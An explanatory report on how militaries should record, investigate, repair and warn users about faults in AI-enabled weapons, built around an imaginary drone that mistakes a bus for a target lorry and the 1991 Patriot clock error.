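The Pentagon had planned something similar without waiting for Congress. In late 2023 it released a toolkit for responsible AI that listed about 70 resources, including an AI Incident Repository that staff could not yet use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* quotes the department's description of the repository as a collection of incidents and failures "for review and to improve future development". The department was also still preparing guidance on responding to incidents.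 The toolkit linked instead to the public AI Incident Database, which cannot accept a classified report about a drone. There is no public sign that the repository has opened, and Wiley's lawyers wrote in June 2026 that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents such as stolen model weights or poisoned training data within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. The defense secretary would decide which models count, so the maker of the drone's narrow lorry-recognition network would probably have no such duty. More relevant to the operator's problem, the bill would also require whoever is accountable for a high-consequence use of AI, including an autonomous weapon,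 to have procedures for passing uncertainty and anomalous outputs to other people for review. According to Vincent, a bipartisan bill of October 2026 would combine reporting requirements with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### A report that an investigator could use

Gillibrand's bill lists what a company's report should contain, including when the incident happened, when somebody discovered it, which system it affected, the suspected cause, the possible effects and the response so far. An investigator trying to reproduce a misidentification needs more detail, because a small change in the light, the camera or the software may make the fault disappear. Here is how the operator might report the bus, with imaginary details.

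| Fact needed | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Drone labelled a civilian bus as a target lorry, turned to attack, then broke off. It released no weapon |
| Time and place | 14 November 2026, 16:41:20 local time by the drone's clock; map reference of the road attached |
| Machine | Serial number 0417; new camera lens fitted on 3 November |
| Software | Flight software 5.12, recognition network 31, both installed on 9 November; mission file and safety-monitor settings attached |
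| Orders and mode | Search for one type of lorry in an approved area, with permission to attack without further approval |
| Conditions | Ten minutes after sunset, light rain; distance 900 metres; camera looking steeply down; no known jamming |
| What the operator saw and did | Target alert at 16:41:22. Vehicle looked too long for a lorry. Pressed abort at 16:41:31 |
| What the drone recorded | "Lorry", 91% confidence, for eight seconds. Lost sight of the vehicle and broke off at 16:41:28. Received the abort order at 16:41:31 |
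| What was really there | Bus with luggage under a tarpaulin on its roof, identified from another drone's video; number of passengers unknown |
| Harm | None. Could have killed the passengers if the trees had not hidden the bus |
| Relation to earlier tests | Test summary mentions buses in daylight but none with loads on the roof |
| Use and similar events | 46 armed search flights by this unit since the update; number of buses passed unknown; a neighbouring unit mentioned a similar case on 11 November |
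| Evidence saved | Original video and complete logs copied at 19:05; unit safety officer holds them |
| Action so far | Commander withdrew permission for attacks on targets that an operator has not selected, and told two nearby units |
| Reporter | Name held separately by the receiving office; willing to answer questions; asks for a reply within 14 days |
| Still unknown | Whether the tarpaulin, the light, the new lens or the update caused the error |

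The operator's account and the drone's record need separate rows because they may disagree. The operator may believe that her abort order saved the bus, but the log shows that the drone had broken off its attack three seconds earlier. If investigators relied on her memory alone, they might conclude that human supervision had worked, when in fact the trees had prevented the attack.

She should also leave the cause open. If she wrote "lens fault", the report might go to a camera technician who would replace the lens and close the case. The number of flights gives investigators a rough idea of how much the unit has used the new software, though they would need the number of buses to estimate how often the software mistakes a bus for a lorry.

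The drone may soon erase the evidence. If its recorder keeps only the latest 20 hours of flight and it flies four hours a day, the record of the bus will be gone after five days. The operator therefore has to save the logs before anyone has decided whether the event was a fault. The drone could fill in much of the table automatically, including the time, software versions, settings and confidence scores. The operator would then describe what she saw, what she did and why it seemed wrong.

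## How does a report become a repair and a better test?

The operator's report about the bus goes to the programme office that bought the drone. American programmes have long handled such reports with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff open a record for each failure and keep it open until engineers have found the cause, corrected it and checked that the correction works. The military handbook on the method, *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (EverySpec, 1995), covers "hardware and associated software". It is older than the kind of neural network that recognises the lorries, but Intertek Inform (2019) still lists it as current.

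A second record covers hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm whether or not anything has failed. *System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense standard that engineers call MIL-STD-882E, sets the rules for this record. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires programmes to follow the standard. The bus belongs in both records because the network made a mistake and the same mistake could kill people next time.

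### Saving the version that failed

The operator has already copied the video and the logs. The programme office must also keep the exact network that was flying, because engineers may be unable to recreate it. Training involves chance, and the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. If the company keeps the training pictures but overwrites the network, a retrained copy might label the bus correctly, and engineers could wrongly conclude that there had never been a fault. The manual requires test plans to track versions of both the data and the model.

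### How severe and how likely?

MIL-STD-882E rates a hazard by how much harm it could do and how often it is likely to do it. "Catastrophic" harm includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million, and "critical" harm includes permanent partial disability. "Marginal" covers injuries that cause at least one lost day of work, and "negligible" covers lesser injuries.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
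|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The bus hazard is catastrophic even though nobody was hurt, because the standard bases severity on what could have happened. Its likelihood is harder to judge, because the standard describes each likelihood level once for a single item and once for the whole fleet, and the two descriptions can lead to different ratings. Suppose a single-use version of the drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. For one drone, that is "unlikely, but possible", which makes the likelihood remote and the risk serious. But an army that launches 10,000 of them should expect about ten mistaken attacks, which fits the fleet description of "occasional"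 and makes the risk high.

When a field report shows that a risk is greater than the programme thought, an official with the right authority must formally accept the risk at its new level. If that level is serious or high, a user representative must agree first.

The method is even harder to apply to software. Engineers can estimate a rotor's chance of failure from historical data, but under the Department of Defense standard, they cannot do this for software. They instead rate software by the possible harm and by how much control it has. The strictest requirements apply to software that could kill and that acts before anyone can safely intervene. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they leave any of this unfinished, the programme must record the risk as high. The manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares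 a case for accepting the risk.

Code analysis suits the drone's abort logic, because a mistake there would be visible in the code. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it looks the same whether or not the network confuses buses with lorries. The difference is in the values that training produced, so engineers could analyse all the code and learn almost nothing about the bus error.

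GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition. The process requires programmes to assess hazards from autonomy and AI, according to the reference site AcqNotes. But 2024 slides hosted by the defence-industry association NDIA describe a working group still considering whether to revise the standard, adopt civilian ones or cancel it.

### An average that hides a fault

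A programme office also has to look for patterns across reports. Suppose the army requires the drone to pick a wrong vehicle on fewer than 1% of flights. It made 300 test flights over a grassy range without a mistake, which gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

so the drone narrowly passed. Units then make 500 flights in the field and report four mistakes, all of them in dust.

| Flights | Number | Mistakes | Observed rate |
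|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, no dust | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Field, no dust | 460 | 0 | 0% |
| Field, dust | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All flights | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

Even if a manager pools all 800 flights, it is doubtful that the drone still meets the requirement. The four mistakes give a rate of 0.5%, half of the 1% allowed, but the army judged the tests by their upper limit, which is about 1.1% for the pooled flights.

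The larger error is to average flights made in different conditions. In dust, the drone picks a wrong vehicle on about one flight in ten. With only forty flights in dust, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 3% to 24%, but even its lower end is three times the limit. The pooled rate also depends on where the army is fighting. Dust was present on 8% of these field flights. In a desert where it was present on 60%, the same drone with the same software would pick a wrong vehicle on about 6% of flights.

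Chance is a poor explanation for the cluster. If dust made no difference, all four mistakes would fall among those 40 flights about once in 28,000 times. Checking many conditions makes it easier to find a pattern by luck, but even with twenty conditions like this one, the probability would be at most about 1 in 1,400. Dust still may not be the cause, because all four flights might have come from one unit whose cameras had scratched lenses. This is why each report needs a serial number.

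### Stop, restrict or keep flying

The army has to decide what to do with the drones before anyone knows the cause. If it makes 100 flights a week, eight of them in dust, it can expect a drone to choose the wrong vehicle slightly less than once a week. Forbidding autonomous attacks in dust would have prevented every mistake reported so far, and it gives up eight flights a week, compared with all 100 if the army grounds the fleet.

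The restriction looks much better, but a drone may still enter dust that nobody forecast, because a convoy on a dirt track raises its own. An enemy who notices the restriction may choose dirt tracks. The army could instead go back to the previous software. The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when a fielded system performs badly. But the earlier version may have faults of its own, such as a radio that is easier to jam.

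In a war, suspending a weapon usually means using a different one. If the army sends crewed aircraft on the dusty missions instead, the ban prevents mistakes if their crews pick a wrong vehicle 2% of the time, but adds to them if the rate is 15%. Sometimes there is no substitute, as in 2003, when switching off the Patriot batteries after the first shootdown would have protected friendly pilots but left troops exposed to ballistic missiles. The case for full suspension is strongest when nobody can identify the dangerous conditions, because then the army can't avoid them with a narrower restriction.

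These judgements are hard to make under fire, so it helps to agree on a rule beforehand. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends writing down the tolerated risk and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. For instance, an army might decide to turn off autonomous attack in any new condition where the drone picks two wrong vehicles in its first 50 flights. A drone with a true error rate of 10% would trigger that rule 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would trigger it 9% of the time. A commander could still override the rule, but would have to give a reason.

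### Finding the cause

The operator's report left four suspects: the tarpaulin on the bus, the fading light, the new lens and the software update. Engineers start by playing the original video through the saved network. If it labels the bus as a lorry again, they can vary one thing at a time. They might get these results:

- the same bus at dusk without the tarpaulin: correct;
- the same bus with the tarpaulin at noon: correct;
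- the tarpaulin at dusk, filmed through the old lens: wrong;
- the original video, played through the network from before the update: wrong.

In that case, the mistake requires both the tarpaulin and the low light, but not the lens or the update. Testing every pair of conditions might have found this before fielding if the list of conditions had included roof loads.

Engineers still need to explain why the network makes the mistake. They may suspect that the training pictures contained too few buses with covered loads. Even if retraining with more of them corrects the mistake, that does not prove the explanation, because retraining on the old pictures might also have changed the answer by chance. A fairer experiment would train five networks on the old pictures and five on the enlarged set. If all five trained on the old pictures still fail and all five trained on the enlarged set succeed,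 the explanation is probably right.

Some faults will not reappear on demand. If the drone fails on 10% of dusty flights, there is a 35% chance that ten dusty test flights will show no failure. Engineers who close a record as "no fault found" after ten good flights may therefore miss a serious fault. They should leave the record open and look for similar reports.

### Choosing a repair

MIL-STD-882E ranks types of repair from most to least effective and tells engineers to use a less effective type only when the better ones are not feasible. The right-hand column applies the ranking to the bus.

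| Rank | Type of repair | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard by design | Remove the mode in which the drone selects its own targets |
| 2 | Change the design to reduce the risk | Retrain the network, or add a heat-sensing camera |
| 3 | Add a safety feature | Block an attack when the vehicle is longer than any target lorry |
| 4 | Add a warning | Alert the operator when the light is too low |
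| 5 | Rely on procedures and training | Order units not to use the mode after sunset |

An order to the units is the fastest of these, and it protects people while engineers work on a better fix. But the standard says to avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill, and an army is not allowed to class the hazard as eliminated just because it has issued warnings.

The higher ranks have drawbacks too. Removing the autonomous mode would end the risk, but it would also remove the reason for buying this version of the drone. The length check might be a good compromise because engineers can test a simple rule thoroughly, although it would miss a short bus.

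### Showing that the repair works

Suppose engineers retrain the network on dusty pictures, and the drone then makes 40 flights in dust without a mistake. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of that would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so the repair has very probably helped. It may still not be good enough, because 40 clean flights give an upper limit of 7.2% on the mistake rate, far above the requirement.

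The army needs 299 clean flights in dust for a limit of 1%, by the same calculation that gave 2,995 clean runs for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The 300 earlier test flights do not count because none was in dust. If there is one mistake, the number rises to 473. At twenty flights a day, 299 flights take 15 days, but if the range is dusty only one day in three, they take about 45. Over that period, the army would lose around 50 field flights if it banned dusty missions and more than 640 if it grounded the whole fleet.

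The army must also choose what to test. The obvious check, replaying the video of the bus, can badly mislead. The imaginary results below compare two repairs on the original video and on test pictures that the engineers have never seen.

| Test | Original network | Retrained on this bus only | Retrained on many covered vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported video | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
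| 200 other buses with roof loads at dusk | 36 taken for target lorries | 30 | 3 |
| 200 vans and farm trailers under tarpaulins | 28 taken for target lorries | 27 | 4 |
| 500 target lorries under tarpaulins | 20 missed | 65 missed | 25 missed |

Both repairs fix the reported case. The narrow one barely helps with other buses, and it makes the network treat a tarpaulin at dusk as a sign of a bus, so the drone now misses 13% of covered lorries instead of 4%. Only regression testing would expose this new fault. The broader repair is much better, but the drone still mistakes 1.5% of the other buses for targets and misses slightly more lorries than before. A commander has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

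The comparison works only if the engineers have not trained on the test pictures. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent set of test data that testers never share with developers and that grows over time. Testers have to replace each picture the system got wrong when they give it to engineers to study, or the hidden set gradually joins the training set. The manual also calls for regression tests to be automated as far as possible. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and reward, because the procedures for testing them are not yet mature. The agents that plan operations in command posts therefore mostly fall outside it.

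### Repairing the process as well

A programme that stops here has improved the drone but not the testing that missed the fault. A second loop corrects that testing process.

Engineers should add the bus, its variants and flights in dust to the test set. If the simulator predicts no mistakes in 1,000 dusty flights but the real drone made four in 40, the simulator's model of dust is wrong. Engineers should correct the model and check it against dusty flights that they did not use for the correction. They should then recheck any earlier conclusion that relied on the simulator in similar conditions, such as smoke or fog.

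The requirement also needs to change. "Fewer than 1% of flights" is an average across all conditions, so it hid a 10% error rate in dust. A better version would demand fewer than 1% in each of several named conditions, or else that the drone recognise the condition and refuse to attack. Testing ten conditions at 299 flights each would take 2,990 flights, or about 150 days of flying, so an army would have to save the strictest proof for conditions that are both common and dangerous. Making the drone refuse to attack in the others would take less testing, but testers would still have to check that it does refuse.

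Finally, somebody should search for the same fault in other systems. The company may have sold the same network to the navy, or trained another product on the same pictures. A search by part number, which works for rotors, would miss a second drone that has different hardware but the same gap in its training data. The department would need a register of which systems share networks and training data, and companies would have to disclose enough to fill it in.

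### Closing the report and watching what happens next

Before closing a hazard record, the programme has to verify that the repair is in place and validate that it works. Ideally, an office that neither designed nor paid for the repair would make the final decision. If the army can't fly 299 times in dust, the programme should record that the risk there is still unproven and that a restriction stays in force.

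Monitoring continues after that. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends collecting logs, telemetry and users' comments from fielded systems, but warns that this takes staff, can disrupt operations and creates data that an enemy would want to steal. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests, and testers must be able to detect data drift promptly. Data drift means that the system's inputs have become different from those in the tests. For example, software can detect that the drone's cameras are recording much hazier pictures than any from the test range, even without knowing whether the drone has picked a wrong vehicle. It could therefore have raised an alarm about dust before the first mistake.

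### When does a change reopen testing or approval?

Every repair changes a system that officials have approved. The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires tests after any change to make sure that critical safety features still work. The senior officials must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, and if the difference takes it outside the earlier approval. They would review it before formal development and again before fielding.

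| Change | New tests | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the map display | Check of critical safety features | No |
| Network retrained to cope with dust | The same check, regression tests and flights in dust | Only if the algorithms now fall outside the earlier approval |
| New state, such as waiting on the ground for vehicles | Tests of that state, as the operational test office directs | Only if the mission now falls outside the earlier approval |
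| Software extended to a second type of vehicle | Tests against the new target and similar civilian vehicles | Probably, because the set of targets has changed |
| Unchanged drone sent from farmland to a desert | More tests if the old evidence no longer gives enough confidence | Unclear, because the rule refers to modified versions |

In the last case, the regional commander has a duty to use the drone only as it has been tested and approved, so it should stay out of the desert until somebody has tested it there.

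The service that owns the weapon first decides whether it needs a review, because the service is responsible for submitting it. An advisory working group will say whether a review is necessary, but only if the service asks. The directive does not define "substantially", so a service in a hurry has a reason to decide that a change doesn't qualify. The rule can also discourage good repairs. A thorough redesign of the recognition software might need two senior reviews, while a small patch that fixes only the reported bus needs none. Reviewers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which kinds of retraining their approval covers and which tests each retrained network must pass.

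### Do defence organisations close these loops?

There are no public data on how often American programmes repair reported faults in autonomous weapons, but there is good evidence about the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four Osprey accidents have killed 20 service members since 2022. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the programme and the services had closed 45 assessments of system risks but had not fully responded to 34 others. Six of the 34 covered general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes. The median age of the other 28 was about nine years. Eight were serious and had been open for a median of ten years, according to Marine Corps Times (2025).

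Those ages make the process look slower than it is, because the risks that engineers resolved quickly are no longer on the list. The Air Current also points out that the programme had already controlled or reduced some of the risks still listed as open. But in a Navy review quoted by Defense One (2025), investigators found that the programme office had identified certain material risks and failed to resolve them in time, with catastrophic outcomes in five of 12 accidents. Newsday reported that the aircraft's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six years for the Navy's other aircraft. The forces kept flying the Osprey under restrictions, which Breaking Defense (2025) said would last until 2026.

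The second loop was also weak. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all fly the Osprey, but they did not routinely share hazard and accident reports with one another's units. From 2020 to 2025 they held no joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures. The department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

In some ways, the Osprey is a poor model for repairing a drone's software. Many Osprey repairs need costly new parts for aircraft across three services, whereas a company can send a new network to every drone overnight. But engineers can usually agree on what a sound gearbox looks like, and they have no comparable standard for a network that recognises lorries in dust.

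The evidence on AI itself concerns purchases rather than failures in the field. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit of 13 purchases at four agencies, found that the Department of Defense does not systematically collect lessons from its AI contracts. Four of the purchases were the department's own, including Maven, which searches imagery for possible targets that people then assess. Maven officials discovered that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold companies to account, and they wrote better ones into later contracts. But no departmental process ensured that officials on the next programme would hear about the problem.

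The same audit describes a civilian case that is closer to the drone's. The disaster agency FEMA used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial pictures. Officials found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the company but kept no record of what they had said, and FEMA then extended its use of the company for another year. Colleagues who used the same contract after a disaster elsewhere might have had no warning. FEMA has since retired the tool.

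Thirteen purchases are too few to show how common such lapses are, and GAO did not check whether the missing lessons led to harm. It recommended that the Department of Defense require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a shared government repository, and the department agreed. Contract lessons could help testers get logs and training data from the next supplier, but the recommendation does not require anyone to tell other programmes about faults in fielded systems, such as a drone that mistakes buses for lorries.

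## How are users warned about what a system cannot do?

Until a fault is repaired, the people who use the system need to know what to avoid. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot missiles were fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Army had known for two weeks that the Patriot lost accuracy when it ran for many hours. It had already written a software fix and had sent crews a warning too vague to help them.

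### How a rounding error hid a missile

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the fault. The Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam for an object that looked like a Scud. The computer then predicted where the object would be next, and the radar looked for it only within the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object was outside the gate, the system ignored it.

The prediction depended on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer, which could hold only 24 binary digits, cut the number short. It lost about 0.0000000954 seconds at each tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

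3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The auditors calculated how far the gate would move from the centre of the target:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

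These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere the auditors give a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second), which would make the last shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the radar was searching the wrong area.

A slow clock should do little harm if the computer only compares two of its readings, because both contain almost the same error. The mathematician Robert Skeel (1992) explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the errors did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. The computer was therefore subtracting times that had been converted with different accuracy. Regression testing is meant to catch this kind of fault, but a short test would have missed it.

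### Two weeks and one vague message

The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days. American commanders did not attach data recorders, because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did, and their recordings revealed the fault. The audit gives these dates:

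- On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.
- On 16 February, the Army released corrected software.
- On 21 February, the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was on its way.
- On 25 February, the Scud hit the barracks. The battery protecting the air base had been running for more than 100 hours.
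- On 26 February, the corrected software reached Dhahran.

The software took ten days to arrive because the Army had to arrange flights and lorries during a war. A message could reach users much faster, but the one they received did not define "very long". Officials told the auditors that they had not expected anyone to run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

They already had the numbers to work out the limit. The Patriot would stop tracking a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, and the shift grew in proportion to time. If it reached 20% after 8 hours, it would reach 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the crew had restarted it at any time in the 20 hours before the attack, the radar would have searched the right place, although the Patriot might still have missed.

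### What a usable warning contains

A crew needs to know when the fault occurs, how to recognise it, what to do about it, how long the warning applies and how sure the sender is. The project office could have given all of this on 21 February without any new tests.

| Part of the warning | Message of 21 February | What the office could have written |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Very long run times" | More than 8 hours since the last restart. Expect the system to lose Scuds after about 20 hours |
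| Sign | The target is offset in the range gate | Do not wait to see an offset. Go by the hours since the last restart |
| Action | None | Restart at least every 8 hours, which takes up to 90 seconds. Restart neighbouring batteries one at a time |
| Duration | New software is coming | Until your battery is running the software released on 16 February |
| Confidence | None | Israeli units recorded the 20% shift at 8 hours, and we have confirmed a loss of accuracy. We calculated the 20-hour limit but have not tested it |

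The rewritten warning gives a limit of 8 hours instead of 20 because 8 is the longest run for which the office had measurements. The extra caution takes little time, since three 90-second restarts a day add up to four and a half minutes, or 0.3% of the battery's time. By comparison, installing new software meant shutting a battery down for one to two hours, and the Army modified the software six times during the conflict. Six batteries protected the airfields and ports of Dhahran, so they could have taken turns shutting down.

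The office should also have asked every battery to report the hours since its last restart. If batteries had reported 30 or 60 hours, officials would have learned within a day that they were wrong about how crews used the system.

### How limits should reach the people who use a system

Testers are usually the first to know a system's limits, so warnings should start with them. When they finish testing, they can write the crews a short statement of the conditions they tested and what they found. For the lorry-hunting drone, it might say that the drone made 300 flights over grass without picking a wrong vehicle, picks a wrong vehicle on about one flight in ten in dust, and has never flown over snow. Untested conditions are easy to leave out because a test report describes what the testers did. But a crew in the mountains needs to know that there is no evidence about how the drone performs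 over snow, or they may assume it is approved for use there.

The US Army already uses a similar document, called a safety release, before soldiers handle a new system in a test. It lists the known hazards, the operating limits and the precautions. An envelope statement would give units in the field the same kind of information, and engineers would revise it whenever they retrained the network.

Training should then let crews practise with the limits. For example, an instructor can put the drone into simulated dust and let the operator watch it select a bus as its target. If a limit is discovered later, a safety notice written like the improved Patriot warning should go to every unit that has the system, including units in other services. Each notice should have a number and an end date. Otherwise crews may keep obeying a restriction that engineers removed months ago, or stop taking the notices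 seriously.

A warning about a measurable limit is best built into the system itself, because an operator may forget a notice she read three weeks ago, especially at four in the morning. The Patriot's screen could have shown the hours since the last restart and sounded an alarm at eight. The drone's software could block an attack when it detects more haze than there was in the tests. This only works for limits that engineers already know about, and in early February 1991 no American engineer would have thought of adding the Patriot alarm.

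### Too much trust and too little

Even a clear warning may fail if the crew trusts the machine more than the warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out most problems and recommended what to do. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3% of those problems. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

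A steady record seems to make this worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. People noticed 33% of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they did well in both cases. A busy operator whose drone has behaved consistently for months may therefore be badly prepared for its first mistake.

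Operators can also trust a system too little, especially if it often raises false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were genuine. When that was 25%, they ignored most of the real emergencies.

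Suppose the drone selects 800 vehicles, 8 of them wrongly, and an alert flags 90% of the wrong selections and 10% of the right ones. The operator gets about 86 alerts, of which about 7 are correct. If she responds to alerts in proportion to how often they are right, she will check about one in twelve and probably catch none or one of the seven flagged mistakes. The experiment did not test alerts this unreliable, so the real figure could differ, but alerts that are nearly always wrong are unlikely to offer much protection.

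Explaining a fault has mixed effects. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, using an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might err, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An operator who learns that tarpaulins at dusk cause the drone to make errors may similarly feel she understands the problem and relax too much. The warning should therefore also give the error rate. It should also say where the drone still works well, or crews may stop using it in conditions where it is safer than the alternative.

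Two experiments suggest that showing users figures for a system's reliability or confidence helps them. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated aid for telling friend from foe. The half who were told how reliable the aid was matched their reliance to its reliability better than the others did. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter put 30 flight instructors in a simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's confidence change during the flight stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. This supports putting warnings on the screen, but only if the displayed confidence is accurate, since the drone that was 91% confident that a bus was a lorry would have misled its operator.

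Users may learn a system's limits better by seeing it fail than by being told about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, though some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

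Most of these participants were students in short sessions, and none was in danger. The percentages may be quite different for a trained crew that expects a missile at any moment. But the direction of the results fits what happened in 2003, when Patriot crews that the Army had trained to trust the software had about a minute to question it.

### Weapons that arrive before the tests end

Units need warnings most when they receive a weapon before its operational testing is finished. The law that delays full production of major weapons until that testing is finished, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 4171*, does not stop the armed forces from using the first few in a war.

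If defense officials decide to field a weapon early, the director of the operational test office must send the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees a report, known as an early fielding report, "as soon as practicable". It must cover the same questions as the final report, namely whether the testing was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law on the office, published by GovInfo, allows the director to give views directly to the secretary without anyone else's approval.

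Suppose the army sends forty drones to a desert after completing 150 of the 300 planned test flights, all over grass and without a mistake. The report could say that the mistake rate over grass might still be as high as 2%, twice the permitted rate, and that there is no evidence of how the drones perform in dust. A commander who read this could keep the drones away from dirt tracks.

But the law doesn't require anyone to send the report to that commander. The report also comes after the decision to field the weapon and has no fixed deadline, so the drones may fly for weeks before it is ready. Another law requires testers to report safety problems quickly to the programme manager, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. The unit then depends on the manager to warn it, and the manager is also under pressure to get the weapon into service. A simple improvement would be to let the testers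 write a one-page statement of limits and require it to arrive with the weapon.

The duty also covers only major programmes and others that the director designates. A cheap drone, or one bought through the quicker middle tier, may fall into neither group. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to an August letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Most of the others would probably get no early fielding report.

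### Warning users without telling the enemy

A good warning describes a weakness, so an enemy who reads it learns how to exploit the system. If the enemy learns that dust confuses a drone, for example, it can drive its lorries on dirt tracks. The army may be tempted to classify the warning so highly that the operators never see it.

Crews do not need every detail, so the army could send them a short order, such as "no autonomous attacks when dust hides the horizon, until you have network 32", and keep the error rates and sample pictures on a more secure system for engineers and senior commanders. Crews would lose some of the benefit of seeing the figures, but a rough description, such as "often picks the wrong vehicle", would preserve part of it.

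Keeping a weakness secret also protects less than it seems to, because the enemy can learn about it by watching the drones. If the enemy then raises dust on purpose, crews who haven't been warned will attack more wrong vehicles, while those who have will not attack in dust. The enemy can still use the dust to hide, and in some battles losing those targets is serious, but it is usually better than hitting a bus.

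Keeping the Patriot's fault secret would have protected little. An enemy who knew that crews restarted their computers every eight hours would not have known when the 90-second gap would come, and other batteries would still have been running during it. The Israelis also shared the data that revealed the fault, and an army that hides its systems' faults from allies has less reason to expect such data in return.

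### The test reports that left public view

Until the summer of 2026, anyone could read 25 years of annual reports from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) on the Pentagon's website. They contained unclassified summaries of major weapons' performance and faults. In one report from the early 2010s, the office's director listed systems with serious problems that should have been found before operational testing began. The reports came out only once a year and had too little detail to replace safety notices for crews, but they let outsiders see whether a fault from the previous year remained.

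On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to these reports, according to POGO. Links to the office's oversight lists also became harder to find. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. The reports are now on a network that requires a Common Access Card, the department's identity card. Getting one involves an FBI background check.

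The department gave a security reason, saying that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The concern is plausible, because software can now process 25 years of reports in minutes and match a radar fault in one with a ship fault in another.

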